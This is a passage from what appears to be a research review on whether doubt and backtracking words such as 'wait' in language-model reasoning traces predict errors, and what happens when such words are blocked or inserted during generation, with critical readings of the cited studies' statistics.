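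GPT-5 mini also annotated excerpts for the same behaviours, without relying on the phrase lists. The correlation between phrase counts and annotations was only 0.32 for backtracking, 0.19 for alternative strategies and 0.11 for verification, and the verification result could have been due to chance. Counting over a fixed stretch of text makes long and short traces easier to compare, but it doesn't make the phrases a better guide to what the model is doing.

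## Markers and accuracy

Across models, more markers tend to go with higher accuracy, because reasoning models write far more markers than standard models and also solve more problems. Within a single model, however, traces with more markers tend to be wrong more often.

| | Correct with few markers | Correct with many markers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36 of 80 (45%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 42% |
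| Model B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 83% |
| Both models | 55 of 100 (55%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 62.5% |

Within each model, traces with many markers are 15 points less accurate than traces with few. With the models pooled, traces with many markers are 15 points more accurate, because most of them come from the stronger model. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Within one model, traces with many markers can be less accurate even if markers have no effect on accuracy, provided that difficult problems cause both markers and errors. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of easy problems and 40 percent of hard ones, however many markers it writes. It writes 100 traces for each kind of problem, and 20 of the easy traces and 80 of the hard ones contain many markers. Accuracy is then 80 percent for traces with few markers and 50 percent for traces with many, entirely because of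 the difference in difficulty.

Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty but not for other causes. An early mistake can lead to both more doubt and a wrong answer, and Kou and colleagues found that planting errors made "wait" more likely. So even if attempts with more doubt are wrong more often, that doesn't show that the doubt did any harm. It may even have helped some attempts reach the right answer.

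### Backtracking words in four models

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) provides data for both comparisons. The researchers had four reasoning models answer 90 competition mathematics problems 20 times each and counted occurrences of ten keywords, including "wait", "but", "however" and "alternatively". They left out traces that hit the token limit.

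| Model | Accuracy | Keywords per correct trace | Keywords per incorrect trace | Tokens per keyword, correct | Tokens per keyword, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 47.7% | 106 | 269 | 88 | 70 |
| R1-32B | 55.5% | 95 | 352 | 117 | 63 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.9% | 182 | 269 | 70 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 78.2% | 188 | 323 | 92 | 102 |

Incorrect traces contain 1.5 to 3.7 times as many keywords as correct ones. The lowest ratio, for QwQ-32B, is doubtful. The paper gives QwQ-32B and LN-Super-49B the same count for incorrect traces (269) and the same overall average (193), but QwQ-32B's average should be about 209 given its accuracy, so there is probably a copying error.

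The pattern is faint between models. LN-Super-49B, R1-32B and DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 193, 213 and 217 keywords per trace, and their accuracy rises in the same order. But DeepSeek-R1-0528 used only 12 percent more keywords than LN-Super-49B, while its accuracy was 30 points higher. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the most accurate model, also had the lowest keyword density, with one keyword per 99 tokens compared with one per 64 to 80 for the other three.

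Other comparisons between reasoning models also don't show higher accuracy with more markers. The s1.1-32B model wrote more "waits" than R1-32B before settling on an answer, but Hwang and colleagues found that it averaged 70.2 percent accuracy on three benchmarks, against 81.0 percent for R1-32B. In most of Kou and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, accuracy rose while "wait" stayed nearly absent. The evidence linking many markers to strong models therefore comes mainly from comparing reasoning models with standard ones.

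Hassid and colleagues call the number of tokens per keyword the length of a backtrack, and they suggest that correct traces contain fewer but deeper backtracks. However, this number is the inverse of marker density, and it counts all the text in the trace, including stretches where the model was not backtracking. R1-32B has 117 tokens per keyword in correct traces and 63 in incorrect ones, or about 8.5 and 16 keywords per 1,000 tokens. Its incorrect traces therefore have nearly twice the marker density, but density does not measure how thoroughly the model pursued any one idea.

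Some of the difference in counts comes from length, since incorrect traces are usually longer. When Hassid and colleagues grouped the traces into bands of 5,000 tokens, incorrect traces still had more keywords in almost every band for three of the models. Among R1-32B's traces of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, for example, correct ones had 171 keywords and incorrect ones 279. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, correct traces had more keywords in six of the seven bands, so the higher count in its incorrect mathematics traces seems to come from their length. On graduate-level science questions, its incorrect traces had more keywords up to 20,000 tokens, as with the other models.

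These comparisons pool different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain the results. R1-32B's traces averaged 15,700 tokens on the hardest third of the mathematics problems and 5,300 on the easiest third, and its correct traces come mostly from the easier problems. Hassid and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem only by length. The shortest of the 20 attempts was correct 14 to 35 percentage points more often than the longest.

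### Hedge rates on two benchmarks

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues correlated the hedge rate of each trace, the share of its sentences with at least one hedge, with whether the answer was correct. A correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and r² is the share of the variance in one variable that the other explains. The last column of the table gives a rough conversion of r to AUROC, which here is the chance that a random trace with a wrong answer has a higher hedge rate than a random trace with a correct one. The conversion assumes that the hedge rates for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance.

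| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | r | Variance explained | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5% | −0.24 | 5.8% | 0.65 |
| Omni-MATH, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.1% | −0.14 | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-R1 | 8.6% | −0.10 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.2% | −0.04 | 0.2% | 0.54 |

More hedging goes with lower accuracy in all four cases, but it explains less than 6 percent of the variance, and the weakest result could be due to chance. The correlations on Humanity's Last Exam look smaller partly because so few answers were correct. When one outcome is rare, even a clear separation between correct and incorrect answers gives a small r. R1's −0.10 there corresponds to about the same separation as Claude's −0.14 on Omni-MATH.

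Difficulty affects hedging, since the median hedge rate on Humanity's Last Exam was about twice that on Omni-MATH. Pooling the two benchmarks would therefore strengthen the correlation, mostly because one set of questions is much harder. Problems within each benchmark also differ in difficulty, and Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain their results.

Trace length predicted accuracy only on Omni-MATH, where accuracy fell by about 6.2 percent for every additional 1,000 words in R1's traces and 3 percent in Claude's. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was low at every length. Both models date from early 2025. Later models answer far more of that benchmark's questions correctly, so the correlations may not hold for them.

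Some single words predicted errors much better than the hedge rate did. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues divided the accuracy of responses containing a word by the model's average accuracy. For R1 on Omni-MATH, this ratio was 0.42 for "guess" and 0.51 for "stuck". Responses containing "guess" were correct only about 30 percent of the time. Ordinary hedges were more weakly linked to errors, with ratios of 0.76 for "possibly" and 0.87 for "could".

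The full list of words linked to errors shows two weaknesses of the method. It includes "combination" and "position", probably because R1 solved only 58 percent of the problems in discrete mathematics, compared with 78 percent in algebra. It also includes "be", "on" and "an", as one would expect if trace length affects the results, since a long trace is more likely to contain any given word. "Wait" and "maybe" are missing, but a word had to appear in at least 300 responses from each model on each benchmark, so one of the models may simply have seldom written them.

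### Changes of strategy

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro examined actual changes of strategy, which they found in about 6 percent of all their traces. In 723,200 traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 2.57 percent with such a shift and 16.44 percent without one. These traces come from three tasks with very different results.

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without a shift |
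|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour (sliding-block puzzles) | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About 83 percent of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, whether or not it changed strategy. This is the main reason the pooled figure is only 2.57 percent. In crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate.

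d'Aliberti and Ribeiro then compared each problem with itself, using a regression with a separate baseline for every problem. In mathematics, the gap shrank from 18.4 to 8.3 points. The crossword advantage shrank from 10.5 to 3.3 points and could be due to chance. For two larger models on the same mathematics problems, the gap fell from 37.9 to 8.3 points (Qwen2.5-7B) and from 17.6 to 5.3 points (Llama-3.1-8B). More than half of the raw gap in mathematics therefore disappears once difficulty is held constant, in all three models.

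The rest of the gap may have causes other than the shift itself. Models may change strategy more often when an attempt has already gone wrong. The mathematics prompt also limited output to 750 tokens, which left less room to finish after starting over. The results cover only unprompted shifts, and prompting a model to reconsider can have a different effect.

A trace counted as having a shift only if it contained a cue phrase such as "wait" or "scratch that" and GPT-4o classified it as materially revising the earlier plan. Hedges didn't count, doubtful cases were treated as no shift, and GPT-4o received at most 4,096 characters of a trace. The 6 percent figure therefore leaves out changes of strategy without a cue phrase, and probably many that came late in long traces.

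A check with looser rules is more relevant to marker counts. At one temperature setting, mathematics traces with any cue phrase were 26.1 percent accurate, compared with 30.1 percent for those without one. When GPT-4o also had to confirm a revision, accuracy in the flagged traces was 16.2 percent. Cue phrases alone were thus a weaker sign of failure than an actual change of strategy. The shares of flagged traces in this check don't match those elsewhere in the paper, so its figures are only a rough guide.

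All three trained models are weak by current standards, and the smallest solved about a third of the mathematics problems. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1, but they report two different shift rates for it on mathematics. The rate in their main text is 0.00 to 0.25 percent, which is at most ten shifts per 4,000 traces and too few to interpret. The rate in the table cited there is 4.7 to 5.2 percent, with accuracy of 17 to 25 percent after a shift and 53 to 56 percent otherwise. R1 normally scores much higher on these problems, so the prompt may have cut its reasoning short.

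### Which markers predict errors at equal length

A few studies have tested whether the wording of a trace helps predict errors after accounting for its length. Wang found more hedges in failed traces on visual puzzles, but no clear difference in the density of self-corrections between failed and successful traces on either these puzzles or relational reasoning problems. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compared traces of similar length and found that incorrect ones contained more repeated calculations and more statements of contradiction, such as "can't be right".

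*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), a study of models that classify classroom talk, also found that "might" and "could" were more frequent in incorrect explanations. The same was true of "I think", the most frequent expression of doubt missing from Kim and colleagues' ten-word list. A list that combines hedges, self-corrections and statements of contradiction may therefore predict errors less well than a list of only one kind.

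Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, keep hedges and checks apart. They built separate lists for each model from 90 of its traces, without using information about which answers were correct. If h is the number of hedges in a trace and v is the number of checking phrases, such as "let me check", their score is

HVR = h / (v + 1).

The score is the number of hedges divided by one plus the number of checking phrases. A trace with 12 hedges scores 4 if it contains 2 checking phrases and 1 if it contains 11. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model acts on it. Both counts grow with the length of the trace, so the division also removes some of the effect of length.

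Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Four models provided full traces, and three provided only summaries. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers.

| Signal | All seven models | Four models with full traces |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge-to-verify ratio (HVR) | 0.751 | 0.767 |
| Stated confidence | 0.745 | 0.748 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | 0.741 | 0.757 |
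| Trace length | 0.696 | 0.674 |
| Length and stated confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 |
| HVR and stated confidence | 0.790 | 0.798 |

The ratio alone does about as well as asking the model for its confidence or sampling ten answers, and it does better than length. Combining it with stated confidence gives the best average, so the two signals are partly independent. This combination's advantage over length combined with stated confidence could be due to chance across all seven models, but it was statistically significant for the four with full traces. The comparison doesn't include a plain hedge count, so it doesn't show how much dividing by checks contributes.

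Traces without any hedge were the most reliable, with correct answers in 96.1 percent of cases. They made up 25.4 percent of the total. Overall accuracy was about 80.5 percent, which implies that about 75 percent of traces with at least one hedge were also correct. The absence of hedges is therefore strong evidence that an answer is correct, but a hedge is only weak evidence that it is wrong.

Models vary greatly in how often they don't hedge. Only 4.3 percent of Qwen3-4B's traces had no hedge, compared with 53.3 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries. The pooled accuracy of 96.1 percent therefore partly reflects which models hedge least, although accuracy without hedges was at least 90 percent in six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had only seven summaries without hedges, four of them with correct answers.

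### Stated confidence and token-level uncertainty

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues judged words more favourably than Pandey and colleagues did because their own measure of stated confidence was a much weaker predictor of accuracy. Their simplest rule marks an answer as wrong if the trace contains any of five words, including "guess" and "stuck". On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this rule was correct 61 percent of the time for Humanity's Last Exam and 65 percent for Omni-MATH. Predictions from stated confidence were correct 51 percent of the time on both, no better than guessing.

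The comparison is unfair to stated confidence. The paper's discussion describes a threshold on stated confidence, but its appendix describes a weighted coin flip, in which an answer with a stated confidence of 95 percent has a 95 percent chance of being classified as correct. Suppose a model states 98 percent when it is right and 95 percent when it is wrong. A threshold of 97 percent would separate the answers perfectly, while the coin flip would classify nearly all of them as correct. These models stated high confidence almost everywhere, so the coin flip could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the researchers also chose the five words using the same responses they tested the rule on, the scores for words are too high.

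Hwang and colleagues related words directly to stated confidence by measuring the probability a model gave to certain words at the start of each paragraph. For R1-32B, the average probability of "wait" was 15.4 percent in correct traces and 25.8 percent in incorrect ones, while that of "therefore" was 4.1 percent in correct traces and 1.6 percent in incorrect ones. Each trace's score is the total probability of words linked to correct answers minus the total for words linked to errors. For three of four models, this score correlated with stated confidence at 0.86 to 0.99.

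Correlations this high probably describe averages rather than individual traces. Two of the rank correlations are exactly 1, which is practically impossible across many individual traces but easy to get from averages for five or six levels of confidence. Averaging removes most of the variation between traces, so the correlation across individual traces could be much weaker.

The same study also comes closest to a direct test against token-level uncertainty. Hwang and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each AIME 2024 problem, discarded the 20 percent with the lowest word scores and took a majority vote among the rest. They compared this with DeepConf, a method that filters or weights responses by the model's confidence in its tokens. Both methods reached 60.0 percent accuracy with R1-32B and 56.7 percent with s1.1-32B. With QwQ-32B, the word score reached 70.0 percent and DeepConf 66.7 percent,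 a difference of one problem out of 30. The word score also uses token probabilities, so a plain count of the words might do worse.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* predicts errors from the model's uncertainty at every token, about both the next token and the eventual answer, without using the words in the trace. It summarises each trace by the average uncertainty near the beginning, middle and end, the slope, and how closely the decline follows a straight line. In correct traces, uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly. On GSM8K, the best predictor for each of five small models had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81, and the first 300 tokens alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.80. On ProntoQA, a set of short logic problems, the scores ranged from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.80.

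The GSM8K scores are close to those of the hedge-to-verify ratio, but they come from different models and questions, so comparing them doesn't establish which method is better. The ratio requires only text and no correctness labels, whereas the uncertainty profiles require access to the model's probabilities and parameters and were fitted to answers already known to be right or wrong.

Hedges in the final answer predict accuracy less well than these signals from the trace. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for unhedged ones. But the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from hedges was only 0.56, because about three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

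## What happens when markers are removed or inserted during generation

Traces with many markers are wrong more often, but difficult problems and early mistakes can cause both the markers and the errors. To test whether the markers themselves affect accuracy, researchers can stop a model from writing certain words, or add words it didn't write, and compare its accuracy on the same problems with and without the change. This isolates the effect of the markers only if nothing else changes with them, and the length of the trace almost always does.

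### Ways to keep a model from writing a word

Before it draws each token, a language model computes a score z(v) for every token v in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summed over every token u.

Token blocking sets the scores of the banned tokens to minus infinity. Their probability becomes zero, and the other probabilities grow in proportion. If the banned tokens had a total probability of P(B), every other token now has the probability

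p_new(v) = p(v) / (1 − P(B)).

Suppose the next token can be "wait", "so" or "the", with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Blocking "wait" raises "so" to 0.75 and "the" to 0.25.

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount λ from a token's score, which multiplies its odds by exp(−λ). In this example, a penalty of 3 would lower the probability of "wait" from 60 to about 7 percent. A penalty of 100 has the same practical effect as setting the score to minus infinity.

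Blocking a word changes the text most where the model gave that word the highest probability. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, examined the 100 responses in which a small reasoning model wrote "wait" most often. Where the model wrote "wait", it had given the word an average probability of 0.88. Blocking a word with that probability makes every other token about eight times as likely, so the model has to continue with a token it had given a low probability.

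Words made of several tokens need an extra rule. Yu and colleagues block the last token of a listed word once the model has written the earlier ones. The model then has to finish the word differently, for instance as "alternative" instead of "alternatively".

Researchers can also tell the model to avoid epistemic markers. Yu and colleagues asked for formal, objective language and listed the expressions to leave out. An instruction can discourage doubt however it is worded, but it also changes the style of the whole response, and the model may not follow it. On MMLU-Pro, the instruction made "wait" more frequent, perhaps because the prompt contained the word.

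### Shorter traces at little cost

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, introduced NoWait, a method that blocks a list of words during generation. To make the list, they ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and looked for the most frequent words around paragraph breaks. The list contains 17 words, including "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", but also "other", "now", "any" and "but".

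The method blocks every token that contains a listed word, so "now" also matches "know", and "any" matches "many". Wang and colleagues removed unreasonable matches, such as "Ohio" for "oh", by hand, so the exact list of blocked tokens depends on their judgment.

The table gives the accuracy of three reasoning models on mathematics before and after blocking, in percent, with the change in response length in brackets. The models had a limit of 32,768 tokens.

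| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (−30%) | 73.3 → 71.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 68.0 (−31%) |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (−29%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (−26%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (−13%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (−14%) |

Responses became 13 to 31 percent shorter, and accuracy rose in five of the nine cases and fell in four. The changes on AIME are too small to interpret. Five runs of 30 problems give 150 answers, so a two-point difference is three answers. Some scores seem to come from fewer runs, since 64.4 percent is impossible with 150 answers but matches 58 out of 90.

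Blocking did more harm on questions about images. Two vision models lost accuracy on all four image benchmarks. The largest losses were on EMMA-mini, where both models had scored lowest before blocking. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's accuracy on it fell from 34.8 to 27.5 percent, while its responses became 60 percent shorter. The paper's claim that NoWait doesn't compromise the models' usefulness therefore fits the mathematics results much better than the image results.

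NoWait removes words but leaves much of the reasoning. When Wang and colleagues instead prompted QwQ-32B to skip its reasoning, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 46.7 percent, although a tighter limit of 10,000 tokens may explain part of the drop. In one trace under NoWait, Qwen3-32B still identified an invalid root of its equation and discarded it. Wang and colleagues conclude that blocking the words raises the threshold for reflection but leaves the more necessary checks in place.

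Ding and colleagues reached a similar result with a shorter list. They penalised "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay" in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500. Accuracy hardly changed at any of the five difficulty levels, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter.

They also report that failures due to excessive reflection or cut-off responses fell from 86 to 37 percent. If these are shares of all failures, and the total stayed about the same, then other kinds of failure rose from 14 to 63 in every 100. The penalty would have prevented many failures of the first kind while causing about as many new errors. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't show that the markers had no effect, since gains and losses can cancel out.

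### Blocking that costs accuracy

Kim and colleagues applied a penalty of 100 to the nine words they had derived from successful corrections while sampling eight responses per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and the 32B version. Accuracy in mathematics fell by around 10 percent. They take this drop as evidence that expressing doubt gives a model information it can use to recover from errors.

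The models partly got around the ban by expressing doubt in other words, such as "On closer look" instead of "Actually", and still going back to the step in question. If the loss comes from missing doubt, it therefore understates what the models would lose if they couldn't express doubt at all.

It could also come from the blocking itself. Several of the nine words have ordinary uses, so blocking them may make a model's sentences worse for reasons unrelated to doubt. Blocking nine equally common words without epistemic meaning would test this, but Kim and colleagues report no such control. *When Is Thinking Enough? (2026)* likewise argues that NoWait's ban can disrupt a model's reasoning and lower accuracy. It proposes leaving "wait" and "alternatively" in the trace and using them as cues to check whether the model has already reasoned enough to answer.

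Steering a model's activations can reduce reflection without using a word list during generation. *ReflCtrl (2025)* describes a steering direction for reflection and tests it on two R1-distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, steering against reflection removed 75 to 85 percent of the tokens in reflective steps, but also 34 to 44 percent of the tokens in other steps. The paper identifies reflective steps by keywords, so a check phrased without them would count as ordinary reasoning.

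### Control words and repeated sampling

Yu and colleagues blocked 31 "anthropomorphic" words in two R1-distilled models. To control for the effect of blocking words in general, they repeated the experiment with random words and with words of similar frequency. The table gives pass@1, the accuracy of a single response, for the 7-billion-parameter model. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks from many areas.

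| Words blocked | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 38.7 | 21.6 | 91.2 |
| Anthropomorphic markers | 66.0 | 41.5 | 23.4 | 89.5 |
| Random words | 61.5 | 39.0 | 20.1 | 88.8 |
| Words of similar frequency | 64.9 | 39.4 | 20.5 | 88.4 |

Blocking the markers gave better results on all four benchmarks than blocking either set of control words, random or frequency-matched. Yu and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to the markers. But the random words include "first", "total", "value" and "result", which a model needs for mathematics, and the frequency-matched lists include "that", "which" and "from". Blocking "that" probably disrupts a model's writing more than blocking "wait". The comparison therefore shows that a model can do without these markers more easily than some ordinary words, but not that removing them changes how it reflects.

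Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini classify the responses as reflective or unreflective. Under token blocking, almost all of the 7B model's reflective responses to GSM8K stayed reflective. In one of them the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and revised its answer. With the instruction, most reflective responses to the same benchmark became unreflective. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points with the instruction and 1.7 points with blocking. This is what one would expect if accuracy depends on reflection rather than on the words themselves, although the instruction also changed the style of the whole response.

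Yu and colleagues also sampled many responses to each problem and found that suppressing the markers often helped more as the number of samples grew. They argue that if models needed the markers, suppression would make correct solutions harder to find even in a large sample. With the 7B model on AIME 2024, blocking the markers raised pass@16 from 48.1 to 58.8 percent. With the 1.5B model on BIG-Bench Hard, the instruction raised pass@16 from 64.5 to 81.3 percent, and the score reached nearly 95 percent with 128 samples.

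High pass@k scores mean little when a question has only a few possible answers, as many in BIG-Bench Hard do. Sixteen random guesses among ten options include the right one 81 percent of the time, and 128 guesses almost always do. Any change that makes more responses end with an answer will therefore raise pass@k, whether or not it helps the model find correct solutions.

The AIME results for the instruction are unreliable for another reason. The 1.5B model's score rises from 6.7 percent for one sample to 23.3 percent for two, but pass@2 can't be more than twice pass@1 if both are averages over the same samples. All the AIME scores in this condition also correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, so they probably come from single draws rather than averages over repeated runs.

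### Why the removal studies disagree

The four studies that blocked or penalised words differ in almost every respect.

| Study | Expressions on the list | Models | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (NoWait) | 17 | QwQ-32B, Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, Qwen3-32B | −2.2 to +6.0 points in mathematics |
| Ding and colleagues | 8 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | almost none |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 32B | around −10% |
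| Yu and colleagues | 31 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B | −5.0 to +2.8 points |

Only "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "alternatively" are on all four lists. Kim and colleagues block "perhaps", "might", "seems" and "actually", while the lists used by Ding's and Wang's teams allow all four of these words. A model under NoWait can't write "maybe" but can write "perhaps" instead, which makes the ban easier to get around. NoWait also blocks "but" and "however", so it affects many sentences that Kim and colleagues' list does not. The results for these lists are therefore not repeated measurements of the same effect.

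The models may also use the markers differently. A ban should save tokens and do little harm in a model that mostly repeats checks, but do more harm in one whose "waits" often precede a better answer. Hwang and colleagues found signs of the second pattern in the 32B model that Kim and colleagues used. Nobody has tested whether this difference between models explains the different results.

When Yu and colleagues blocked the words on their list, the 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME fell from 15.1 to 10.1 percent, while the 7B model's rose slightly. They suggest that the larger model has more ways to express a check without the banned words. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues' models are even larger and lost accuracy.

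The effect of removing markers also depends on how hard the problem is. On easy problems the first answer is usually right, so losing a check does little harm. AIME problems for a 1.5B model and image questions on EMMA-mini are among the hardest tests for the models concerned, and they show some of the largest drops in accuracy.

Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, and this limit probably influenced their results more than anything else. In the self-distillation study by Kim and colleagues, the same 7B model averaged about 13,000 tokens on hard mathematics problems when it worked without help. It scored 21.6 percent on AIME 2024 under Yu and colleagues' limit, and 50.0 percent in Kim and colleagues' paper on epistemic verbalization. The higher score is the better of two temperature settings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. MMLU-Pro questions have at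 most ten options, so guessing should score at least 10 percent on average. The 1.5B model scored 7.7 percent, so many of its responses must have contained no usable answer.

A tight length limit can reverse the result of an experiment that blocks markers. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems when it can write as much as it needs, and blocking markers lowers this to 54. Blocking also shortens the correct solutions, so 50 percent of them fit within a tight limit, compared with 40 percent of those written normally. Under that limit, the model solves 27 problems with blocking and 24 without it.

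The same mechanism could favour NoWait slightly, because Wang and colleagues counted responses as wrong if they reached the length limit. Their limit was about twice the average length of an AIME response, so it probably affected far fewer responses. Reporting accuracy at several limits, along with the share of unfinished responses, would show how much of any gain comes from finishing in time.

### Adding "wait" when a model tries to stop

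An inserted "wait" can help for at least three reasons. It gives the model more text to compute with, it expresses doubt, and it is a particular word that the model has learned to follow with a check. If A is the accuracy after each kind of continuation, and the continuations with a phrase are equally long, these effects are:

Extra computation = A(neutral phrase) − A(no phrase)

Expressed doubt = A(doubt in other words) − A(neutral phrase)

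The word itself = A("wait") − A(doubt in other words)

A neutral phrase might be "Let me continue". Without that condition, an experiment can't separate doubt from extra computation.

The best-known insertion method comes from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces and then controlled how long it reasoned, which they call budget forcing. To extend the reasoning, they replaced the token that would have ended it with "Wait". The model often went on to check its answer and sometimes corrected it. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50 to 57 percent, or two more problems out of 30.

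Later experiments show that the gain doesn't continue indefinitely. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (2025)* added such phrases up to eight times, alternating between "Wait", "Alternatively", "But hold on" and "But wait" to keep the model from repeating itself endlessly. A 7B model trained with the paper's method held up better than the alternatives for up to six additions, but its performance dipped at eight. The same model trained with an older method, STaR, got worse throughout. *Continually self-improving AI (2026)* also mentions repetitive loops as a limit of budget forcing, and suggests varying the inserted words or penalising repetition.

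*Does Thinking More always Help? (2025)* describes two ways of inserting "Wait" into a trace. One adds it a set number of times, and the other keeps adding it until the trace reaches an exact length. In both, more insertions come with more text, so either could cause a change in accuracy.

Inserting "Wait" can make a model write more, but whether this improves its answers depends on what the model has learned to do with the extra text. *Budget Internalization (2026)* studies models trained by reinforcement learning under a fixed token limit. These models become more accurate within that limit but benefit less from longer reasoning. The researchers inserted "Wait" up to four times, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and included a control without a cue. The trained model wrote more but did not regain the ability to turn extra tokens into higher accuracy.

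The word "Wait" may not be essential. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling (2025)* replaces it with a new token and uses reinforcement learning to teach the model how to continue after it. The paper also cites earlier work that added extra tokens to a model's input just to give it more computation. If tokens with no everyday meaning can improve answers, an improvement after "wait" doesn't have to come from doubt.

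Inserting a marker can also make later markers more likely. Ding and colleagues put a single "wait" into 100 responses that had none, and over the next 20 tokens the model was about 100 times as likely to write the word again. The probability could still be small if the word was very unlikely before. But because one marker can lead to another, a cluster of "waits" is weaker evidence of doubt than the same number spread across a trace.

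### Doubt cues in failed attempts

Kim and colleagues tested insertion on responses that had already gone wrong. They collected the incorrect responses of Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, two models without reasoning training, on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. They cut each response after 20, 50, 80 or 90 percent of its length and had the model continue four times from the cut under each of five conditions:

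- No added text.
- "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right."
- The same sentence followed by "Let me reconsider."
- "Wait, is that correct?"
- "Wait, let me double-check."

None of the phrases indicates where the error is. A short expression of doubt led to the correct answer for about 15 percent of the failed responses, and every cue did better than continuing without one. Recovery became less common as the cut moved later. Without a cue, it fell almost to zero when the cut was at 90 percent, so the advantage of the cues was largest there.

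The comparison with plain continuation is valuable because some failed attempts would succeed on a second try even without a cue. An early cut removes most of the wrong reasoning, so the model may take a better path when it resumes. Without this comparison, Kim and colleagues would have credited the cues with these recoveries too.

The five conditions also show that the choice of word matters little. Cues with "wait" worked slightly better than cues with "hmm", and expressing doubt was enough without a promise to reconsider. But every inserted phrase expresses doubt or announces a check, so the conditions can't show whether doubt itself matters. After 90 percent of a wrong solution, the model may need only a line or two to state its answer, and any sentence that delays the answer could give it another chance to get it right. Inserting a neutral phrase at the same cuts, with continuations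 of equal length, would show how much of the gain comes from doubt.

The recovery rate may also overstate the chance of success for a single insertion. If Kim and colleagues counted a response as recovered when any of the four continuations was correct, and each continuation had the same chance, then a 15 percent recovery rate corresponds to about a 4 percent chance per continuation.

The experiment added cues only to wrong responses, so it doesn't show how often a cue would spoil a correct one. Qwen3-14B-Base got 29.2 percent of its answers wrong on a similar set of problems. If adding a cue to every response corrected 15 percent of the wrong ones, accuracy would rise by 4.4 points, not counting any correct answers the cues spoiled. Spoiling just over 6 percent of the correct answers would cancel this gain. A user who doesn't know which responses are wrong would have to take that risk.

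### A second pass with a cue to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did apply a cue to right and wrong answers alike. They had their models answer a problem once, then queried them again with the same settings and an added sentence: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Across checkpoints and temperatures, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500 rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent, a gain of 8.41 points. The gain was 0.45 points on cryptic crosswords and 0.01 points on Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved.

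This gain is compatible with the same study's finding that accuracy was lower in most traces where the model changed strategy spontaneously. Spontaneous changes may occur mainly in attempts that are already failing, whereas the researchers triggered reconsideration in every case.

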